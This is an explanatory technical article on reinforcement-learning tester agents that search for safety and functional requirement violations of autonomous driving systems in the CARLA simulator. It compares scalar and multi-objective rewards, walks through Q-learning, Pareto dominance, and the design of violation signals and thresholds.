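# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for testing several safety requirements of an autonomous vehicle at once

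## How a learning agent tests an autonomous vehicle in simulation

In an autonomous vehicle, software uses data from cameras and other sensors to control the steering, throttle and brakes. Developers need to know where the vehicle fails before it carries passengers. Simulation lets them test many situations without putting anyone at risk, but the number of possible situations is unlimited, so they have to choose which ones to try. One approach uses a second program to choose them. This program alters the traffic, weather or light around the simulated car, measures what happens, and learns by trial and error which alterations lead the car to break a requirement. It does this through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices using numerical feedback.

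A requirement is a condition that the vehicle must meet, such as avoiding collisions (a safety requirement) or finishing the route in the time allowed (a functional requirement). Real vehicles have many requirements, so the tester must decide what the learning program should pursue. Single-objective reinforcement learning combines the measurements for all requirements into one number, while multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate number for each.

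In both designs, a learning program called the *tester agent* looks for failures in an automated driving system, called the *vehicle under test*. The software of the vehicle under test stays the same throughout testing.

### A test drive as a closed loop

A simple way to test driving software, called offline testing, is to give its neural network one camera image at a time and check the steering angle it outputs. This can find individual wrong predictions, but whether they matter depends on what the car does afterwards. Offline testing leaves that out, as Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023) explain in *DeepQTest*.

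Online testing runs the whole driving system in a simulated world. The loop is closed because the car's commands affect what its sensors register next. A slight drift to the left changes the next camera image, which changes the next steering command, and after some seconds the car may be out of its lane. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) say in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* that this build-up of small errors is why online tests reveal failures that offline tests often miss.

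Their formal description divides a drive into time steps. Roads, buildings and trees stay as they are for the whole drive, while other vehicles, pedestrians, weather and light can change from step to step. With a tester agent in the loop, each step runs as follows:

- the tester agent changes one of the changeable elements, for example by making the fog slightly thicker;
- the simulator computes the new surroundings and passes the matching sensor data to the vehicle under test;
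- the vehicle under test returns commands for steering, throttle and brakes, and the simulator moves the car;
- a monitor measures how close the vehicle has come to breaking each requirement.

The monitor measures a violation signal for each requirement. For the requirement not to hit the car in front, the signal can be based on the gap between the two cars. Ul Haq and colleagues set a threshold for each requirement and treat the requirement as broken if its signal exceeds the threshold at any step. A vehicle that briefly follows too closely therefore fails, even if it then drops back.

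None of these steps requires access to the driving software's internals, which testers often lack because another company developed the software.

One complete drive is a *scenario*. Lu and colleagues' testing tool, DeepQTest, ends a scenario when the car reaches its destination, collides, or has been unable to move for a set time. Scenarios are slow to run, and Ul Haq and colleagues report an average of five minutes per simulation and more than 600 hours of computing for their whole evaluation.

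### What the tester agent learns

The basic terms of reinforcement learning have the following meanings when the learner is a tester:

- The *state* is the description of the current moment that the agent receives, such as the positions and speeds of the vehicle under test and its neighbours, and the weather.
- An *action* is one change that the agent can make to the surroundings. The actions that Ul Haq and colleagues allow are small: the throttle of the car in front goes up or down by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fog by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 100.
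- The *reward* is the number that the agent receives after an action.
- An *episode* is one run from start to finish, which here means one scenario.
- A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Learning consists of improving this rule.

A tester agent gains reward when the vehicle under test crashes, unlike a program that learns to drive, because the tester's task is to make the vehicle do badly. In this field, the agent's "success" always means the vehicle's failure.

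*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example of such a reward. It simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with an agent controlling how the pedestrians accelerated and how much noise entered the car's sensor readings. If the drive ended without a collision, the agent lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 times the remaining distance between car and pedestrian. It also received a small penalty at every earlier step, which grew as its action departed from the predictions of a statistical model of pedestrians and sensor noise. The agent therefore scored highest by causing a collision through fairly ordinary behaviour. The distance term penalised a near miss less than a wide one, which Koren and colleagues found sped up learning. Their driving model ignored any pedestrian who had not yet stepped onto the road, and the agent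 found collisions that exploited this weakness.

An agent's reward often comes several steps after the actions that led to it. Ul Haq and colleagues describe a scenario of four changes: rain makes the road slippery, fog reduces visibility, the car in front speeds up so that the vehicle under test accelerates into the empty space, and then the car in front brakes abruptly. The collision comes only after the fourth change. An agent that maximized only immediate reward would have no reason to make the third change, because letting the car in front pull away widens the gap and seems to make a collision less likely.

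The *discount factor*, written γ, deals with this. It is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted sum

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the reward after the first action, $r_2$ the reward after the second, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward that follows the fourth change counts at 0.9³, or about 73% of its face value, when the agent is choosing the first. With γ at 0.5 it counts at 12.5%, and the agent has much less reason to prepare a crash several steps ahead.

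A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Once the Q-values are accurate, the agent can choose the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

### One step of Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard method for estimating these values from experience. The agent starts with arbitrary values and corrects one of them after every action:

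$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and the max term is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between the value estimated from the new experience and the old estimate. The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate.

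Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fog is thick, the car in front is 12 metres ahead, and the agent makes that car brake. The old Q-value for braking in this state is 2.0. The gap shrinks and the agent receives a reward of 0.5. In the new state the best available action has a Q-value of 4.0. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1:

- the new evidence suggests a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.1;
- the difference from the old estimate is 4.1 − 2.0 = 2.1;
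- the updated Q-value is 2.0 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 2.21.

Ul Haq and colleagues used the same discount factor but a learning rate of 0.01, which would have moved the estimate only to 2.021. A low rate makes learning slower but less sensitive to a single unusual result.

Over many drives, the update passes value from later changes to earlier ones. A crash first raises the Q-value of the last change before it. When the agent next arrives in the state where it made that change, the higher value enters the formula through the max term and raises the Q-value of the change that led there. The agent can therefore come to favour a change that brings no immediate reward.

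The agent must also try actions that do not currently look best, or it will keep repeating the first thing that worked. It usually does this by choosing an action at random with a small probability ε. Ul Haq and colleagues started with only random actions, reduced them to one in ten over the first 20% of the search budget, and kept that rate for the rest of the search.

Basic Q-learning stores the values in a table with an entry for each pair of state and action. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the designer must round them to use a table. Ul Haq and colleagues placed the cars on a 10-by-10 grid and rounded speeds to one decimal. If the rounding is too coarse, the agent cannot distinguish between situations that require different actions.

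*Deep Q-learning*, which Lu and colleagues use in DeepQTest, replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the Q-values from the state. Two additions make training more stable. A *replay memory* stores past steps, and the network trains on random samples from it because consecutive steps of one drive are too similar for the network to learn much from them. The program computes the max term with a second copy of the network, which it refreshes only at intervals, so that the target does not shift with every update to the first.

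### Feedback during the drive or after it

Search-based testing is the main alternative to a learning agent. A typical search method runs a group of candidate scenarios, scores each by how close the vehicle came to violating a safety requirement, and creates new candidates by combining and altering the better ones. The score is usually available only after the simulation ends, so the method cannot use it to change the surroundings during that drive. Ul Haq and colleagues accept that search works very well when the surroundings stay constant.

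The difficulty grows when the traffic and weather change during the drive, because each candidate must then specify the whole sequence of changes in advance. Three options at each of 20 steps give about 3.5 billion sequences. Ul Haq and colleagues allowed four hours for each run. At five minutes per drive, that is enough for roughly 48 drives, each with one score. A tester agent faces just as many sequences, but it receives a reward after every change and picks the next change knowing how the car has just reacted. If the car slows down earlier than usual, the agent can respond within the same drive.

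The evidence that a learning agent finds more violations than other testing methods is mixed. Ul Haq and colleagues reported that their method, MORLOT, found significantly more violations than random testing and two search methods. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment under the same settings but removed a distortion caused by how the original study measured collisions. MORLOT's advantage over random testing disappeared. They suspected two causes. Parts of the reward gave the agent contradictory or useless feedback, and table-based Q-learning had to divide a continuous state into discrete pieces. Neither problem is inherent to reinforcement learning, but a tester who adopts the method will face both unless the design avoids them.

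### The simulator, the driving systems and the forerunners

Much of this research runs in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced in *CARLA* (2017). Researchers can choose the car's sensors and the conditions around it. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes CARLA as a standard platform for the field. Two driving systems are often tested. Transfuser, which Chitta, Prakash and colleagues present in *TransFuser* (2022), combines camera images with readings from LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance, and learned to drive by imitating example drives. Interfuser, the subject of *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (2022), also combines data from several sensors and adds a safety controller that restricts the car to actions it classes as safe.

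The use of reinforcement learning to look for failures came to cars from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) set out a general framework for finding the most likely path to a failure and applied it to a prototype system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The pedestrian-crossing experiment then applied the idea to road vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) found that the method tended to return crashes that no driver could have avoided and to repeat the same types of crash, so it added knowledge about driving to the search to widen the range. DeepCollision, described in *Learning Configurations of Operating Environment of Autonomous Vehicles to Maximize their Collisions* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), used deep Q-learning with a reward based on the probability of a collision, and produced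 more collisions than choosing the surroundings randomly or greedily. All of these looked for a single kind of failure. MORLOT (2022) tested many requirements at once but assumed that they were independent of each other. In work from 2025, revised in 2026, researchers at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway and Mondragon University in Spain tested requirements that depend on one another. They used Envelope Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a separate reward for each requirement.

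## Why several requirements call for more than one reward number

Before designing a reward, the tester has to decide what the tests should find. One goal is to find at least one failing scenario for each requirement, such as one drive in which the car hits a pedestrian and another in which it leaves its lane. Another goal is to find joint violations, which are single scenarios in which the vehicle breaks two or more requirements.

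Ul Haq and colleagues designed MORLOT to find one failure per requirement. They want the smallest set of scenarios that together break as many requirements as possible, so a second collision adds nothing once the set contains one. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in the Simula and Mondragon study *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Critical Scenario Generation of Autonomous Vehicles*, instead look for joint violations. They define a critical scenario as one that breaks every requirement in a chosen set. Their experiments use sets of two, which gives ten pairs from five requirements.

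Finding joint violations is a larger task than finding one failure of each requirement. Five requirements need at most five failing scenarios to show one failure of each, but they form 26 combinations of two or more. A campaign that seeks only joint violations can also miss a requirement that the vehicle never breaks together with another, even though each joint violation counts as a failure of every requirement it breaks.

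### Independent and interdependent requirements

The choice of goal depends partly on how the requirements relate to each other. Two requirements are independent if breaking one does not change how likely the vehicle is to break the other. Ul Haq and colleagues give the example of keeping a safe distance from the car in front and obeying traffic lights.

Two requirements are interdependent if breaking one changes the chance of breaking the other. Wu and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to complete its route and causes a collision as a result. This could happen if the car stops in a traffic lane and the driver behind reacts too late.

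The simulation's rules also link that pair. Wu and colleagues end a drive when the car collides, so a car that collides before its destination automatically fails to complete the route. The number of joint violations of these two requirements may therefore be less informative about the driving software than it seems.

Testers should use data to check how requirements are related. Ul Haq and colleagues examined the failures MORLOT had detected and found that collisions with other vehicles and red-light violations both depended heavily on how the car in front moved. The same change in traffic can therefore contribute to violations of either rule, even though the rules are separate.

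Wu and colleagues measured the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the signals in each of their ten pairs. The correlation between distance to other objects and route completion, the pair closest to their own example, was 0.04 and not statistically significant. Only two pairs had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value, the level they treat as moderate. These paired the difference between the car's speed and that of surrounding traffic with route completion and with jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. These figures come from one driving system, Interfuser, on six roads, and could differ for another vehicle.

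### The multi-objective Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The multi-objective version changes only the reward, which becomes a vector. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write it as ⟨S, A, T, γ, μ, **R**⟩. In vehicle testing, the symbols have these meanings:

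- S, A and γ are the states, the tester agent's actions and the discount factor, as before.
- T gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action. It covers the simulator and the vehicle under test together, which is possible because the vehicle's software stays fixed.
- μ gives the probability of each starting state.
- **R** is the vector reward, with one entry for each of two or more requirements.

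The value of a policy π is then also a vector:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma \mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2 \mathbf{r}_3 + \dots \mid \pi\right]$$

Each **r** is the reward vector after one action, and 𝔼 stands for the average over many drives. The agent adds up each requirement's rewards separately, so a policy for testing two requirements has two totals.

Single numbers always have an order: one policy is better than another, or they are equal. Vectors often have none, because one policy may come closer to causing a collision while another delays the car more. The usual way to compare them is Pareto dominance, which Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define as follows. Policy π dominates policy π′ if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

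$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff \left(\forall i:\ V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'}\right) \text{ and } \left(\exists i:\ V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'}\right)$$

The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. A tester can compare individual scenarios in the same way. A scenario with violation signals of (0.9, 0.3) dominates one with (0.9, 0) because the two have the same signal for the first requirement, and the dominating scenario comes closer to breaking the second.

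### What a weighted sum can hide

Suppose violation signals range from 0 to 1 and a requirement counts as broken at 0.8. The tester agent can produce three scenarios, and the scalar reward gives each requirement a weight of 0.5.

| Scenario | Signal for requirement 1 | Signal for requirement 2 | Weighted sum | Requirements broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | none |
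| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 |

The sum ranks B first, although the vehicle breaks no requirement in B. An agent that maximises this sum learns to produce drives that are moderately bad in two respects but contain no failure. The sum also gives A and C the same score, so it cannot show that the vehicle breaks different requirements in them.

A tester must keep the entries separate to compare each one with 0.8. This comparison retains A and C and discards B. Pareto dominance alone would not discard B, because B beats A on requirement 2 and C on requirement 1. All three scenarios are therefore on the Pareto front.

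Different weights would change the ranking. With 0.6 on requirement 1 and 0.4 on requirement 2, A scores 0.54, B 0.50 and C 0.36. The agent now looks for A but has even less reason to look for C. Reversing the weights favours C over A. No single pair of weights ranks both failing scenarios above B, so a tester who relies on weighted sums needs at least two pairs to make the agent seek both. Other cases can have useful outcomes that no weighted sum would select.

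The equal-weight sum can also mislead a tester who wants scenarios that break both requirements. A scenario with signals of (0.85, 0.85) breaks both, but its weighted sum is 0.85, which is lower than the 0.875 for a scenario with signals of (1.0, 0.75) that breaks only the first.

### The budget argument

Another option is to run a separate campaign for each requirement, each with its own scalar reward. Ul Haq and colleagues object that this wastes simulation time. Splitting their four-hour run equally among six requirements would give each one 40 minutes, or about eight drives, which is very few for an agent that has to learn by trial and error.

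Some of that time would probably reveal no violations, because the vehicle may never break certain requirements in the conditions available. One of the six requirements was not to hit static objects such as traffic signs. Ul Haq and colleagues ran four testing methods ten times on each of three roads, and none of the 120 runs produced such a collision. They attribute this mainly to the distance between the objects and the road. On the left-turn road, no run produced a red-light violation either, and on the right-turn road, none produced a lane departure. On each of those two roads, an equal split would have used a third of the budget on requirements that no run violated. The tester could not easily have avoided this, because those requirements differed from road to road.

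The argument is plausible, but Ul Haq and colleagues did not test it by running the split-budget alternative. That alternative would also waste less time than an equal split if it ended each campaign as soon as its requirement failed, gave the remaining time to the next campaign, and recorded any other violations along the way. It would still need a rule for when to give up on a requirement that never fails.

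A weighted sum also needs only one campaign, so budget is no reason to prefer a vector. The vector's advantage comes later in the campaign, once the archive contains a collision. A tester with separate entries can then ignore the collision signal and concentrate on the remaining requirements, while a fixed sum keeps rewarding more collisions.

### The case for a single reward

Some researchers hold that a scalar reward is enough for every problem of this kind. Roijers and colleagues cite Richard Sutton's hypothesis that maximising the expected total of one numerical reward can express everything people mean by goals. This reward hypothesis allows for problems with several objectives but implies that a designer can always convert them into one. To do so, the designer chooses a function that turns each value vector into a number, then defines an ordinary Markov decision process whose total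 reward equals that number.

If the designer knows the weights and the function is a weighted sum, the conversion is exact. Suppose an agent receives rewards of (0.2, 0.6) and then (0.4, 0.1), with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and equal weights. Discounting and adding the vectors first gives (0.56, 0.69), and the weighted sum of these totals is 0.625. Weighting each reward first gives 0.4 and 0.25, and their discounted sum is also 0.625. The agent therefore loses nothing by receiving only the weighted number at each step.

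The scalar version also has practical advantages. Tabular Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy under standard conditions, and scalar methods have many tested implementations. Wu and colleagues, for example, could use DeepCollision's implementation for their single-reward tester. A multi-objective learner that must work for many weightings of the objectives has to learn more from the same number of drives.

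A reward vector may also help little when one requirement is almost impossible to break. Interfuser kept the time to collision so long that the tester agents could hardly break the requirement on it. Wu and colleagues suggest that pairs of requirements that included this one effectively became single-objective problems, and that this is why the scalar method tended to do better on them.

A scalar reward can also be more than a plain sum. In the example above, the designer could add one point for every signal that reaches 0.8. A and C would then score 1.45, and B would still score 0.50. This solves the ranking problem, but the agent would still receive the bonus each time it found A again. To prevent that, the designer would have to change the reward whenever the archive gained a new type of failure, which requires tracking the requirements separately.

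Hayes and colleagues raise five objections to the usual practice of adjusting a scalar reward by hand until the agent behaves acceptably:

- The designer tries only some of the possible weightings and may stop far from the best one.
- Engineers end up guessing at trade-offs that other people should decide.
- A single score does not explain why the agent preferred one action to another.
- Some preferences do not fit a reward that simply adds up over time.
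- If preferences change, the agent needs retraining.

Their evidence for the objection about incomplete search comes from two studies of a wet clutch, where the controller had to engage the clutch quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several ways of combining the two aims, and some of the resulting policies were better than the earlier study's.

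Some of these objections matter less than others in vehicle testing. A monitor can log every violation signal even when the agent learns from their sum, so developers can still see which requirement failed. The trade-offs are also less delicate than in Hayes and colleagues' reservoir example, where the weights affect who suffers floods and who goes short of water. The objections about incomplete search and about preferences that a sum cannot represent apply fully to testing.

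### When the tester needs a vector

Roijers and colleagues distinguish three cases by what people know about the weights, and Hayes and colleagues add three more. The table applies these cases to vehicle testing with invented examples. The last column shows whether the learner should produce one policy or a set to choose from.

| Case | What happens with the weights | Example in vehicle testing | Policies needed |
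|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown weights | They become known only after learning | A regulator will publish its priorities next month | Several |
| Decision support | Nobody can state them, but people can choose between results | Safety and comfort engineers disagree about what matters | Several |
| Known weights | They are fixed before learning | The test plan gives every requirement equal weight | One |
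| Interactive decision support | The learner asks about preferences as it learns | Engineers rank sample failures during the campaign | One |
| Dynamic utility function | They change over time | A requirement stops counting once the archive has a failure for it | Several |
| Review and adjust | People revise them after seeing the results | A review shows that collisions with cyclists need their own signal | Several |

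If the weights are unknown during learning, the designer cannot use them to combine the requirements into a single reward. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a transport system that must balance travel time against the cost of pollution credits. The price of credits changes constantly, and computing a new plan every day may take too long. The operator can instead compute in advance a set of plans that contains a best plan for every price.

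Decision support is for people who cannot give meaningful weights at any stage. Roijers and colleagues point out that weighing hypothetical trade-offs is harder than choosing between actual alternatives. A test engineer may not know how many near misses are as bad as one unfinished route, but can decide which of two failing scenarios to investigate first.

Known weights make the scalar reward a good choice as long as the tester wants a weighted sum. A threshold such as 0.8 is different, because a signal of 0.79 counts for nothing and one of 0.8 counts in full. The tester then has to decide whether to apply the threshold to each drive or to the average over many drives. Hayes and colleagues call the rule that turns a vector into a single number a utility function, written u. Applied to the total reward vector **G** of a drive, it gives two different criteria:

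$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{G})\right] \quad \text{(each drive)} \qquad\qquad u\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\right) \quad \text{(the average)}$$

The two calculations give the same result for a weighted sum but can give completely different results for a threshold. Suppose the scores in the example are totals for a drive, and a policy produces scenario A in half of its drives and scenario C in the other half. Its average score is (0.45, 0.45), which violates no requirement and is dominated by the score of a policy that always produces B. Yet every drive under the mixed policy contains a violation, while no drive under the always-B policy does. A tester looks for failures in individual drives, so the per-drive calculation is the relevant one. Hayes and colleagues note that research on multi-objective reinforcement learning has mostly used the average and has studied the per-drive calculation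 much less.

Rules of this kind also cause trouble for standard Q-learning, which assumes that the value of a drive is the sum of its parts. Roijers and colleagues show the problem with a rule that scores an agent by the lower of its two totals. A tester might choose this rule for joint violations, since a high score requires both totals to be high. In a certain state, the agent can choose between an action worth (4, 4) and one worth (0, 5):

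- If it has already earned (3, 3), the totals would be (7, 7) or (3, 8). The lower totals are 7 and 3, so (4, 4) is better.
- If it has already earned (5, 0), the totals would be (9, 4) or (5, 5). The lower totals are 4 and 5, so (0, 5) is better.

The best action depends on the rewards the agent has already received, which the ordinary description of the state leaves out. Adding them to the state solves this in principle, but can create so many states that the problem becomes too large to solve.

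An agent with a vector reward can keep the separate totals that such a rule needs, but its algorithm must also apply the rule. Envelope Q-learning, which Wu and colleagues chose for joint violations, still compares actions by weighted sums.

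## Turning requirements into violation signals and choosing what the tester may change

A weighted sum depends on the scale of its terms, so the tester has to put the violation signals on comparable scales before an algorithm combines them. The tester also has to decide when a signal counts as a violation and which parts of the traffic the agent controls. These decisions limit what a test campaign can find, regardless of the learning algorithm.

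In the 2026 revision of their study, Wu and colleagues define five requirements, turn each into a reward, and give the agent control of two vehicles near the autonomous car.

### Five requirements and their thresholds

| Requirement | Measurement | The vehicle breaks it when the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a distance from other vehicles | Dis: gap to the nearest vehicle | below 5 m |
| Stay clear of an imminent collision | TTC = gap ÷ closing speed | below 1.0 s |
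| Finish the route in time | RC = distance driven ÷ route length × 100% | below 100% |
| Give a smooth ride | Jerk: change in acceleration per second | above 0.9 m/s³ |
| Keep pace with the traffic | SD: difference between the average speeds of the car and of the vehicles around it | above 0 m/s |

Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before two vehicles meet if both keep their present speed and course. A shorter distance does not always mean a shorter TTC. A car following 3 metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite TTC because the gap is not closing, while a car 40 metres away and closing at 20 metres per second has a TTC of 2 seconds.

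Route completion (RC) is a functional requirement with a strict threshold, so a car that covers 99% of its route in the time allowed has failed.

Passengers feel jerk when a driver brakes abruptly. If acceleration rises from 0 to 1 m/s² in one second, the average jerk is 1 m/s³, which is already over the threshold.

The threshold for speed difference (SD) is also strict, because any difference above zero, even 0.1 m/s, violates the requirement.

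### From measurements to rewards

A drive in this set-up has five time steps, and the agent takes one action in each. A step lasts for 40 of the simulator's smallest units of time, called instants. The monitor measures the signals at every instant, but the agent receives only one reward vector per step. Wu and colleagues therefore use the worst instant of the step:

$$\mathbf{R}(t) = \left[\max_j h_1(t_j),\ \max_j h_2(t_j),\ \dots,\ \max_j h_n(t_j)\right]$$

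Here $h_i(t_j)$ is the degree to which the vehicle violates requirement i at instant j of step t. If another car cuts in and the gap goes from 12 metres to 3 and back to 11 within one step, the reward is based on the 3 metres. Measuring the gap only at the end of the step would miss the danger.

In practice, Wu and colleagues calculate two of the signals differently. For route completion, they use the progress between the start and end of the step, written ΔRC. For speed difference, they average the speeds over the step before comparing them.

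The five rewards are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_{Dis} &= 1 - \mathrm{nor}\left(\log(\min Dis + 1)\right) \\
r_{TTC} &= 1 - \mathrm{nor}\left(\log(\min TTC + 1)\right) \\
r_{RC} &= 1 - \mathrm{nor}(\Delta RC) \\
r_{Jerk} &= \mathrm{nor}(\max Jerk) \\
r_{SD} &= \mathrm{nor}(SD)
\end{aligned}
$$

There are two exceptions. If the car collides, $r_{Dis}$ and $r_{TTC}$ are both 10. If the car makes no progress, $r_{RC}$ is 0.

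The function nor() scales its input to the range from 0 to 1. Without it, the choice of units would affect how much a distance in metres and a jerk in m/s³ each contribute to the sum. A simple way to normalise is to choose a cap, treat any larger value as equal to it, and divide by the cap. The "1 −" reverses the signals for which a low value is dangerous, so that a higher reward always means a worse violation.

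The logarithm makes the reward more sensitive at short range, so the agent gets clearer feedback when a collision is near. With a cap of 50 metres and no logarithm, closing the gap by two metres would always add 0.04 to the reward. With the logarithm, going from 50 metres to 48 adds 0.01, while going from 3 metres to 1 adds 0.18. Adding 1 inside the logarithm keeps it defined at a distance of zero, where the reward would reach 1.

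### One step in numbers

Suppose that during one step the nearest vehicle comes within 3 metres and the shortest time to collision is 2 seconds. With illustrative caps of 50 metres and 20 seconds, the first two rewards are:

$$r_{Dis} = 1 - \frac{\log 4}{\log 51} \approx 0.65 \qquad\qquad r_{TTC} = 1 - \frac{\log 3}{\log 21} \approx 0.64$$

Suppose also that the car covers 10% of its route, with a cap of 25%, and that jerk peaks at 2 m/s³, with a cap of 10 m/s³. The reward for route completion is then 1 − 10/25 = 0.6, and the reward for jerk is 2/10 = 0.2. All four rewards are on the same scale.

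Now suppose that the car hits the other vehicle during this step, and that progress and jerk are as before. Distance and time to collision both jump to 10, while jerk stays at 0.2 and could not exceed 1 even in the most violent impact. The effect on an equal-weight sum depends on which two requirements the campaign tests:

| Pair of requirements | Sum without the collision | Sum with the collision | Limit for any step without a collision |
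|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and time to collision | 0.64 | 10.0 | 1 |
| Distance and jerk | 0.42 | 5.1 | 1 |
| Route completion and jerk | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

For distance and jerk, a collision with no jerk would score 5.0 and one with the highest possible jerk would score 5.5, so jerk hardly matters once the agent has learned to cause collisions. Without discounting, a whole drive without a collision scores at most 5, because each of its five steps scores at most 1. The collision step alone scores at least that much. An agent meant to look for joint violations of the two requirements would therefore learn mainly to cause collisions.

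A collision adds nothing to the reward for route completion or jerk. It can reduce the agent's total reward, because it ends the drive and leaves no further steps in which to collect more.

Wu and colleagues chose the value of 10 to make collisions stand out from less severe events. They also say they normalise the signals because they consider all requirements equally important. The collision bonus works against that balance whenever distance or time to collision is paired with one of the other three requirements. In the first version of their study, a collision scored 1, the top of the normal scale, which kept the signals balanced but meant that a crash scored little more than a very near miss.

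MORLOT's rewards jump far more when a violation occurs. As Giamattei and colleagues describe it, most of them are 1 divided by the remaining distance to a violation, so a gap of 3 metres gives a reward of 0.33, and 1,000,000 once the violation occurs. The large reward is less of a problem in MORLOT because it learns a separate table of Q-values for each requirement and never adds the million to another signal.

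### Deciding whether a drive broke a requirement

The rewards guide the agent during the drive. Afterwards, the tester needs a rule for deciding which requirements the vehicle broke. MORLOT counts a violation if a requirement's signal crosses its threshold at any step. Wu and colleagues compare the threshold with the average of the step values over the drive or, for route completion, with the total progress.

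The two rules can give opposite answers. Take a drive that ends in a collision with another vehicle:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Average | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest distance (m) | 30 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 12.8 | 5 |
| Shortest time to collision (s) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The car broke both requirements under the any-step rule but neither under the averaging rule, even though it crashed. A separate collision count would include the crash, but the count of joint violations for this pair would not.

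Averaging, as well as Interfuser's caution, may explain why Wu and colleagues found hardly any violations of the time-to-collision requirement. Their agents did cause collisions in the campaigns that included this requirement, and time to collision falls to zero when two vehicles collide. But a five-step drive counts as a violation only if the shortest times from each step average less than 1 second, so even a drive that ends in a crash will usually pass. A tester who wants to find short moments of danger should score each drive by its worst step instead.

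How the monitor detects a collision also matters. Giamattei and colleagues found that when the simulator's collision sensor registered an impact, the distance between the two objects was usually close to zero but not exactly zero. A monitor that counts a collision only when the distance reaches zero misses these crashes. On the left-turn road, random testing recorded an average of 9.2 collisions with the vehicle in front per four-hour run when the monitor used the sensor, and 0 when it used distance alone.

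### What the agent observes and controls

The agent's state in the 2026 revision consists of 40 numbers:

- ten for the vehicle under test, covering its position, heading, velocity, acceleration and rate of rotation;
- the same ten for each of the two other vehicles;
- five more for each of the other vehicles, comparing it with the vehicle under test (distance, difference in heading, and differences in velocity, acceleration and rate of rotation).

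With the comparison values, the network doesn't have to learn how to calculate quantities such as the distance between two cars from their positions.

In the first version of the study, the state had only 15 numbers, all about the vehicle under test. The agent could not observe where the other road users were, so two quite different traffic situations could produce the same state. The revision corrects this, but the state still leaves out the camera images the driving software uses to make decisions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that including sensor data might improve the agents.

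At each step, the agent chooses from 12 actions, each of which assigns one of six driving behaviours, such as changing lanes, accelerating, slowing down or braking hard, to one of the two other vehicles. Five steps give 12⁵ = 248,832 possible sequences for one starting position. The agents trained for 1,200 drives, so they could try fewer than 0.5% of these sequences.

The list of actions also limits which failures the campaign can find. The revised study has no pedestrians and no changes in weather, so it cannot reveal a failure that depends on either, however long it runs. MORLOT's agent has 17 actions, which cover the car in front, a pedestrian, fog, rain and the height of the sun, but it has to learn the effects of more kinds of change from the same number of drives.

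Wu and colleagues restrict the two vehicles so that the traffic remains realistic:

- Both vehicles start in a proper lane, at a safe distance from the car and from each other, and face the direction of travel.
- The agent chooses the behaviour, but CARLA's built-in autopilot carries it out. The agent can order a lane change but cannot steer the vehicle sideways into the car.
- Changes of speed are gradual, and a speed control keeps each vehicle within the limit.

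The limits apply to one behaviour at a time, so a vehicle that changes lanes to the left, then to the right, brakes hard and then accelerates has obeyed all of them, although few drivers would behave that way.

Limits on an action can also make it useless. The first version of the study allowed the agent to place pedestrians 10 metres ahead of the car and 10 metres to the side. They moved at 0.94 or 1.43 metres per second and stopped if they came too close to anything. Even at the higher speed, a pedestrian needs about seven seconds to reach the car's path. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the 10 metres in less than one second, so the pedestrian could affect the car only if the car had almost stopped.

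### Signals that give the wrong impression

Two signals can respond to the same event. Every collision with another vehicle brings both distance and time to collision to zero, so a joint violation of these two requirements may be a single failure counted twice. A joint violation is more informative when it comes from separate events, for example when the car follows one vehicle too closely and later approaches a different one too fast. The tester can distinguish these cases by recording which vehicle caused each violation and when.

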